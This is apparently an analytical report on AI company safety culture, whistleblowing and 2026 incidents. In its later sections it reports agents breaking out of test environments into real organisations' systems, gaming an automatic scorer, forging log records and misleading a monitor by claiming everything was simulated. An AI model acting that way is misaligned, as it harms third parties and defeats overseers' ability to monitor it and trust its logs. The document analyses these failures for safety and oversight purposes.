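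None of this research looks directly at the people who test the most capable models. The companies in Ali and colleagues' study each had roughly 6,000 employees or more, so it did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which were smaller than that in 2022. Safety staff at those two companies may have more influence than an ethics team at an advertising business, because both companies were founded with safety as a stated aim. They may also face more pressure, because a launch is now worth so much money.

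### Robinson's argument for learning from aviation and nuclear power

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. He resigned after three and a half years, and in early October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He blamed the company's way of working and described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

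OpenAI releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. David Robinson, a former safety lead at the company, thought this had worked well for chatbots, whose mistakes are mostly small enough to fix afterwards (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). But agents act in the world, and he worried that a future one might be able to resist being shut down, and nobody would then get a second attempt. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*) and asked for "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in Drudge Retort, *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

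Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* sets out the two changes he wanted. The first was for AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields. The main thing he wanted them to take from aviation and nuclear power was redundancy, meaning several independent safeguards, so that a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. The second was new science to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching, which he thought companies needed before building much more capable systems.

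OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. According to Mint, OpenAI also pointed to wider work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring.

Robinson's description fits how OpenAI built its internal safeguards better than it fits the company's recent launch decisions. OpenAI adopted the half-hour rule and the list of behaviours to escalate after the Hugging Face break-in, and it introduced Control Room after a shutdown had failed. But it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra only days before the essay appeared, and no member of the public had been harmed first.

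Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, had already reported much the same complaint from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment. The problem for Leike's team may have been a shortage of computing power more than culture. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, but Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker, reports that it got about 1% to 2%. A team with so little computing power will find problems late, whatever its colleagues believe about safety.

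The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is imperfect. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so engineers have time to learn how it fails, while AI companies replace their best models within months. Airlines and power stations also answer to regulators who can ground a fleet or close a plant. AI executives meeting at the White House on 29 September 2026 committed to self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, and President Trump strongly opposes government rules. An AI company that adopted an airline's procedures could therefore drop them if its quarterly results were poor.

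Robinson gave a partial answer when he told Scott Simon that government could make redundancy an expectation. The older industries didn't start out with mature technology and strict oversight either. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, American nuclear operators set up their own body to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong incentive, because an accident at any plant could have ended the industry, and they had the backing of a federal regulator.

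A harder problem is knowing what the safeguards should check. Engineers can specify the temperature that a reactor core must not exceed, but Robinson complains that the AI industry has never properly defined alignment and that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. An AI company could therefore copy the checklists and still have nothing definite to put on them. Robinson more or less concedes this when he calls for new science.

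Redundant safeguards can also protect less than expected. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in 900. An agent searching for a way out makes joint failure more likely, because it can look for a weakness the safeguards share. People also relax when they know there is a backup, as OpenAI's staff may have done on 20 September.

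NASA also had layers of review, and none of them stopped the Challenger launch. Redundancy is surely one reason aviation is far safer than it was, so this example doesn't refute Robinson. But it suggests that an AI company would need to copy the habits that make people use the safeguards, and those habits are harder to write down than the safeguards themselves.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt that he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. His conclusion is consistent with Morrison and Milliken's account, although he reached it after 12 launches and then stated it publicly.

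### Remedies and how well they work

Training people to speak up is the most obvious remedy, and hospitals have tested it with mixed results. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthetists, some of whom took a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation in which colleagues made doubtful decisions. The workshop made no significant difference to how often they objected. May Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) found that trainee anaesthetists challenged their seniors more after practising in a simulator and discussing how it went, but the study had no untrained comparison group. Trainees may learn to speak up more easily than people with settled habits, or practice may work better than a workshop. Neither study measured what happened to real patients.

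Confidential reporting of near misses has a better record. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines.

The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for people who report an accidental violation within ten days. These protections address the fear of blame, and sharing the reports addresses the problem United's warning ran into.

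In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic service, said that reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year after the change. An increase in mistakes can't explain a rise that large, so controllers must have been leaving many mistakes unreported.

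The aviation evidence is strong that protecting people who report brings out warnings, but much weaker that it prevents crashes, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better engines and navigation. Reporting also creates work, because someone has to read 980 reports. AI companies could probably copy the confidentiality easily, but they would be slower to agree to share the results with competitors.

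The third remedy is to let anyone stop the work. Toyota's car factories have a cord that any worker on the assembly line can pull when something looks wrong. Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adopted the idea in 2002 and allowed any employee to halt care that seemed unsafe. Cathie Furman and Robert Caplan (2007) reported that staff raised about three alerts a month at first and about 17 a month by 2005. The hospital was describing its own programme and had no comparison group, and some of the increase may just reflect growing familiarity.

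People who have the authority to stop work may not use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had that authority in April 2010, when a pressure test on the well gave abnormal results. They convinced themselves that the results had a harmless explanation and carried on, and 11 people died in the explosion that followed. US regulators later required offshore companies to give every worker this authority. The title of *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber et al., 2018) describes the obvious difficulty with using it. The study examines what helps and hinders workers who want to stop a job for safety.

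In August 2026, OpenAI gave its on-call staff the authority to end an experiment, and the confusion on 20 September suggests they were not yet used to it. Drills would help, and so would praising people who stop a job that turns out to be harmless. If the first engineer to halt a large training run over a false alarm gets into trouble for it, others will notice and may hesitate to halt one themselves.

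For all three remedies, researchers have stronger evidence about how often people speak up or stop work than about whether fewer disasters follow, because disasters are so rare. An organisation that has one every ten years would need many decades to find out whether a new rule had halved the rate. AI companies could learn faster about whether people speak up and stop work, because they handle so many alerts. A company could introduce a stop-work rule in half of its research teams, plant the same realistic warnings in all of them, and measure how long each warning takes to reach someone who stops the job.

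## Whistleblowing: going around the normal chain

A rule that lets anyone stop the work does little to help a tester whose manager has already heard a warning and decided to carry on. The tester can accept the decision or turn to whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone outside the normal line of management, either within the organisation or beyond it.

### Six routes around a manager

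Suppose the head of safety reads that the invoice assistant pays forged invoices and approves the launch anyway. The tester could try any of these routes, listed roughly from closest to the decision to furthest from it.

| Route | What the tester gains | Risk to the tester | Risk to the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-level manager (the boss's boss) | A quick hearing from someone who knows the product | A resentful boss | The senior manager hands it back to whoever rejected it |
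| Hotline | A written record, often anonymous | Colleagues may guess who called | Staff who mostly handle harassment and expenses may not understand it |
| Board | People who can overrule the chief executive | Executives may see disloyalty | Directors meet rarely and get most of their facts from executives |
| Regulator | Power to demand documents, and often legal protection | A long case and a damaged career | No regulator may have authority over a danger that is legal |
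| Press | Public pressure within days | Dismissal or a lawsuit, usually with little protection | Detail disappears, and the company treats the matter as a leak |
| Resignation | Freedom to speak, unless an exit agreement forbids it | Lost income, shares and perhaps a visa | The person who understood it best can no longer see the evidence |

An anonymous report can still reveal who made it. If only two people handled the forged invoices, an anonymous call about them leaves only two likely callers. Investigators also can't ask the caller questions unless the hotline has a way to write back, so they may close a sound report for lack of detail.

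Taking a concern higher inside the company is the least drastic choice, but it may achieve nothing. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree but little changed, according to *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Star-Advertiser. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring in 2026 had much the same experience.

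### What research on whistleblowers has found

In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli counted a report as effective if the practice stops within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the report. They argued that the outcome depends on the reporter, the recipient, whoever is responsible for the practice, the practice itself, and the kind of organisation. They expected a report to be more effective if the reporter is credible and powerful and has clear evidence, and less effective if the reporter is anonymous or the organisation depends on the practice. This was only a theory, but it gives another reason to expect that an AI company will fix a faulty server sooner than it will slow its training schedule.

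Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports from employees of US public companies, using records from a company that runs hotlines for other businesses. Companies with one standard deviation more reporting, roughly the gap between an average company and one with more reports than five in six, had about 7% fewer material lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements. So a busy hotline is probably a good sign. But well-run companies may both receive more reports and give people fewer grounds to sue, in which case the hotline would explain only part of the difference.

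Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the frauds exposed by someone other than management, employees exposed about 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of these frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

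In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. Retaliation rates vary widely across surveys. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US association that surveys workers, found that 79% of Americans who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation in 2020, up from 44% in 2017. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals.

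Managers are unlikely to have become nearly twice as vindictive in three years, so the figures must depend heavily on how retaliation is defined and who is asked. The people in the fraud study had exposed major scandals under their own names, which is one of the most provocative ways to blow the whistle. All three figures also rely on whistleblowers' accounts of their employers' motives. The figures support the claim that retaliation is common, but they don't establish how likely it is for an engineer at an AI company.

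### When the danger is legal

Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised Kokotajlo and others without charge, pointed out that traditional whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal activity. Many warnings about AI concern things that are legal, such as training a model faster than staff can monitor it. These warnings are also forecasts that experts dispute, whereas an investigator can usually establish whether fraud happened.

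A correct forecast can also look like a false alarm. If 20 employees each report a danger that has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, about 19 will seem to have been wrong. The test in a law or company policy therefore has to be whether the employee's belief was reasonable at the time, because the outcome is very weak evidence of that.

The fraud findings about access apply best to AI companies. Employees expose frauds because they see records that outsiders don't, and this gap in access is even wider when a company uses a model only internally. The findings about rewards apply less well, because a warning about a future accident recovers no money to share with the whistleblower.

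### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI discouraged former employees from criticising it by including a lifelong promise not to disparage the company in its standard exit papers. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he resigned in April 2024, which put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

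Vox reported on the agreements in May. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. It also said it would drop the clause and release former employees from it. Press coverage led OpenAI to change the policy within weeks, which helps explain why people use this route despite its risks.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that bar people from criticising them over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent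 expert body, support open criticism, and not punish anyone who goes public after other routes have failed. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. US senators then asked whether the company itself followed the strict rule against retaliation that it imposed on its suppliers (*Letter to OpenAI*, Senator Schatz's office). OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven leading developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

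A published whistleblowing policy lets staff check what the company has promised them before they report a concern. But no leading developer appears to have published an independent audit of its reporting system, so outsiders can't tell how many reports a company receives, how long it takes to respond, or how many of the people who made reports still work there a year later.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

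Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026, days after METR reported on the Hugging Face break-in. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

His warning spread far beyond the industry. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI research so that safety work can catch up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that on 12 September Altman also promised outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. Coxon's warning was only partly responsible for these responses, since the break-in had already alarmed people and more than a thousand staff at AI companies had signed a letter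 in July calling for a slowdown.

Resigning worked well for a message about the whole industry, but it would have been a poor way to get a particular fault repaired. Coxon's warning didn't give managers a specific test to rerun or server to disconnect, and neither did David Robinson's resignation essay the following month. Both men chose when to leave, so their employers could not respond by claiming to have fired them for misconduct.

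### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve models' chain of thought because it gives a rare view of how a model makes decisions. Wang, a co-author, was a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team and had coined the term "pacing".

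Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, describes the months before. Over the summer, staff at AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build them. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI chat channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

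By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the break-in. He had argued internally that METR would get too little access, while Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

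On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

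Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

- Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. In a post printed by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and "nothing was put in writing".
- Balesni said the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.
- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by mistake, which she reported at once.

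On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. Financial Express quotes their complaint that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They denied leaking anything to The Information. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and continue supporting open discussion with outside researchers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

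OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

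Neither side has proved its case. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which rule they broke. Its explanations are also hard to reconcile. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, and that using Signal was unapproved but not the only reason for the dismissals. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to contact with METR, but Korbak says the company gave him that contact as the reason.

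The researchers have shown that they disagreed with the company and that it then dismissed them, but not that the disagreement caused the dismissal. Korbak wrote that he "believed" his warnings about monitoring were the reason, and Balesni used similar words. The disappearing messages hurt both sides, since the deleted chats might have incriminated the researchers or cleared them. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

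The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. That hasn't happened so far. Later in October, OpenAI announced the results of a pilot with METR and Redwood and promised further partnerships. METR has since hired Greenblatt. The damage inside the company is harder to see, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm it. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns.

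### Telling retaliation from discipline

A hypothetical example shows why we can conclude so little from the public facts. Suppose a company's safety department has 200 people, 20 of whom are outspoken critics of the company. The company dismisses three people from the department for careless contact with outsiders, all of them critics. If everyone in the department was equally likely to break the rule, the chance that all three would be critics is about one in 1,150, which looks damning for the company.

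Suppose instead that only 25 of the 200 talk to outsiders, and that they include all 20 critics. The chance that three rule-breakers drawn at random from this group are all critics is about 50%, so we learn almost nothing from the same dismissals. OpenAI's case may well be closer to this. An honest leak inquiry would start with people who talk to outside researchers, and in a safety team those are often the people pressing for outside scrutiny.

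Knowing how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things would help, but only the company has those records. Its explanation looks weak if dozens of employees used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, and much stronger if it dismissed everyone it caught, including people who had never criticised it.

Motives can also be mixed, since a manager may be glad to find a real violation by someone troublesome. OpenAI's history makes people suspicious, though the earlier cases are disputed as well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company used a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated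 against a male employee, which she denies.

The company could improve its procedure without publishing personnel files. Before dismissing anyone who had raised a safety concern in the past year, it could send the case to an outside lawyer who reports to the board. The lawyer would see the evidence, the person's earlier warnings and the penalties for comparable violations. The employee would get written reasons naming the rule, the act and the date, and could agree to let the lawyer publish a short conclusion. The company could suspend the employee's access to secrets during the review.

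Some employees would raise a concern just to get this review. That would be a nuisance, but the review would only delay a dismissal by perhaps two weeks. Clear rules on outside contact would probably help even more. If OpenAI had given Korbak an approved, recorded channel for talking to METR's investigators, both sides could now point to the messages.

### What the law protects

Three sets of rules matter most to staff at the leading American companies. One of them is still only a bill.

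| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Apply to the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, including contractors, trainees and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Which disclosures | Catastrophic dangers, and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers |
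| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and investigators inside the company | The company, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Federal authorities, Congress or managers |
| Main gap | Most other staff, and serious dangers short of catastrophe | Legal dangers, and probably staff based outside Europe | It isn't law |

Under SB 53, a danger counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents reach the internet in May 2026 might have doubted that the danger met this threshold. The engineer could still be protected for reporting a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk, but would first have to know that the statement was false.

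SB 53 has some strong provisions for those it covers. Companies can't use contracts to prevent protected disclosures. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief directors on the reports every quarter. In court, an employee has to show only that a protected disclosure contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

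That test might help Korbak, whose job probably made him a covered employee. His internal warnings about monitoring would count if he reasonably believed they concerned a catastrophic danger. His messages to METR are different, because the list of protected recipients doesn't include outside auditors, even those the company invited in.

The European rules protect more kinds of people. They also presume that punishment after a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Someone can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people can report AI companies anonymously and receive replies. The rules cover only breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignored such a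 risk could be breaking the law. It's less clear that these protections cover an engineer in San Francisco who is worried about a model used only inside the company.

The American bill comes closest to what the 2024 signatories wanted. Sayidali, Koch and Ganz argue that its standard of a "substantial and specific" danger is familiar, because federal law has used it for government employees for decades. A private employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a federal agency might have no clear protection today. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would not offer rewards, which seem to have made a big difference in healthcare.

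Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that it was still pending on 5 November. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If Congress passes neither before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

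Congress could also override some existing whistleblower protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a House proposal would replace state safety laws for the most capable models, including California's, with federal rules. Employees could lose protection if the federal rules had weaker whistleblower provisions than California's SB 53.

### The case against wider protection

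AI companies have valuable secrets, and a rival or a foreign government could use a careless disclosure as easily as a regulator could. Anthropic gives METR's staff access much like an employee's, but forbids its own employees to discuss model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. Broader whistleblower protection might also lead a company to show safety findings to fewer people. An engineer who saw a strange alert would then be even less likely to know that a colleague had seen it before.

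Most warnings don't need to reveal much. Someone can report that agents reached the internet on a certain date and that nobody stopped the run without describing how the model works. The law can also protect someone who gives a document to an official who must keep it confidential, while still letting the company punish someone who posts the same document online.

Bad-faith reports are a smaller worry. Requiring a reasonable belief excludes people who invent a danger to embarrass a manager or save their job, and EU countries must penalise those who knowingly report falsehoods. Honest mistakes will be more common, and each takes investigators some time. But an AI company that already pays people to look into thousands of automated alerts can probably also look into a few dozen reports from people.

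Balesni's warning is harder to accommodate because the danger lay in the models' design, which was secret. He could hardly explain to an outsider why a particular architecture would be difficult to monitor without describing it. To receive such a warning safely, a regulator would need secure systems and staff who understood the architecture, and it would have to recruit those staff from the same small group of people the companies are competing to hire.

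## When evidence from outside prompts the response

Employees are not the only people who find faults in a company's models. Customers, victims, rivals, journalists and outside researchers find them too. Suppose that the head of safety has approved the invoice assistant despite the tester's forged invoices. Outside evidence could still change the company's behaviour in four ways:

- A customer phones about missing money, and the company learns of a problem.
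- A rival admits that its own assistant paid forgers who supplied new bank accounts, so engineers know which old payments to check.
- A newspaper prints the customer's story, and doing nothing starts to lose the company sales.
- The tester goes back to the head of safety with the customer's complaint, which is harder to dismiss than a test result.

A customer's call or a rival's admission helps a company that would fix the fault if it knew about it. Bad publicity and more leverage for the tester matter more when managers already know about the fault and have decided not to fix it.

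### How OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review

Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its systems when OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its own models were responsible. Anthropic then decided to check its old cybersecurity tests for anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), events moved quickly:

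- On Thursday 23 July, staff began reviewing transcripts, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations.
- On 24 July, they identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.
- On Monday 27 July, they notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved.
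- On 30 July, Anthropic published its account.

In the worst of the three incidents, Claude obtained access keys and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither knew that they were until that week. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins either.

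OpenAI's disclosure, which contained no information about Claude, prompted Anthropic to ask whether any model had got out of a supposedly sealed test. Anthropic already had the records it needed to answer, some of them about three months old. Once people knew what to look for, they found the three incidents in about a day.

### Why spot checks would probably have missed them

Anthropic later acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the evaluations. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched in July, or about one in 23,500.

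If a reviewer picks *n* of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of missing a given bad run is 1 − *n*/141,006. The chance of missing all six bad runs is roughly that number to the sixth power.

| Runs checked at random | Chance of including at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 55,000 | 95% |

Even a sample of 55,000 would have had only about a 13% chance of catching all three incidents, because four of the six runs hit the same organisation and the other two organisations were each hit in a single run.

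These figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises a bad run on seeing it. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the run by Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the model's reasoning was hidden from it.

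Random samples are good for measuring common faults, such as an assistant misreading a date. A company needs a targeted search to find rare faults, and even that can miss cases. Anthropic missed the fourth break-in in its July search because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts.

Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Few developers could search on that scale, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out.

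A rival's accident can also lead a company to search too narrowly for its own. Anthropic first checked sealed tests that might have leaked, as OpenAI's had, which is probably why it took so long to find Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### Anthropic's change of mind in September

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. On this view, Claude attacked real systems because it had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real.

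Its September reassessment put more of the blame on the models. Researchers concluded that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. When they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run.

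The newest model's decision to stop attacking also became less reassuring. When researchers restarted the model from points in its transcript, it usually carried on attacking, so the decision may have been luck. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

Closing the internet connection would not make the model less reckless, so Anthropic also looked at how it had trained the model. It revisited a choice it had made between two versions before releasing Mythos 5. It had trained one on tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It had trained the other without those tasks and had also discouraged it from asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within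 the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable.

Anthropic now considers leaving out the boundary tasks a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. It had chosen a version that people liked using despite a faint warning in the numbers. OpenAI had earlier made nearly the opposite mistake with GPT-4o, when it trusted good numbers over its testers' unease.

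Nobody is known to have argued for the other version at the time, so the outside evidence didn't vindicate a known dissenter. But the case shows how an incident can make a company take an old finding more seriously. Without the break-ins, Anthropic would have had much less reason to revisit a small difference between two test scores, let alone publish it.

### One testing firm and three AI companies

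Irregular also tested models for other companies. It said it notified all the relevant AI companies in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026). Irregular hasn't said whether Anthropic's review prompted the notifications, but the timing suggests it did. If so, Hugging Face's disclosure indirectly led to discoveries at Anthropic, Meta and Google within about two weeks.

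Meta's case became public in early August. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited unnamed people who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta confirmed the incident and promised a full retrospective. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

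Google took longer to disclose its incident. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Google learned of this in July, according to Khaleej Times' *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026). Google made sure the three companies knew and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, but it confirmed the events publicly only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. By then it was one of the few leading AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

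Google said its safety measures had worked, since Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real (*How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Financial Express). Stopping is better than continuing, but three cases can't support much confidence. A model that stopped only half the time after identifying a real company would still have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three cases. Anthropic's restarted transcripts are another reason for caution, since its model had also stopped the first time.

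Google had fixed the fault and told the victims before any newspaper wrote about it. Press coverage then made the incident public, which could help other developers who use outside testers.

### METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let three outsiders investigate its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. OpenAI paid them no fee but covered the AI analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

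The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, some of them already in the first set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Investigators who see only the records that match a company's idea of what happened will have trouble noticing if it is wrong.

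Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers, so the widely held idea that they attacked to steal them was wrong.

The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained false records that agents had deliberately created. The ones the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but they are a problem for incident reviews because logs are usually the best evidence of what happened.

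Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators' 91-page account appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

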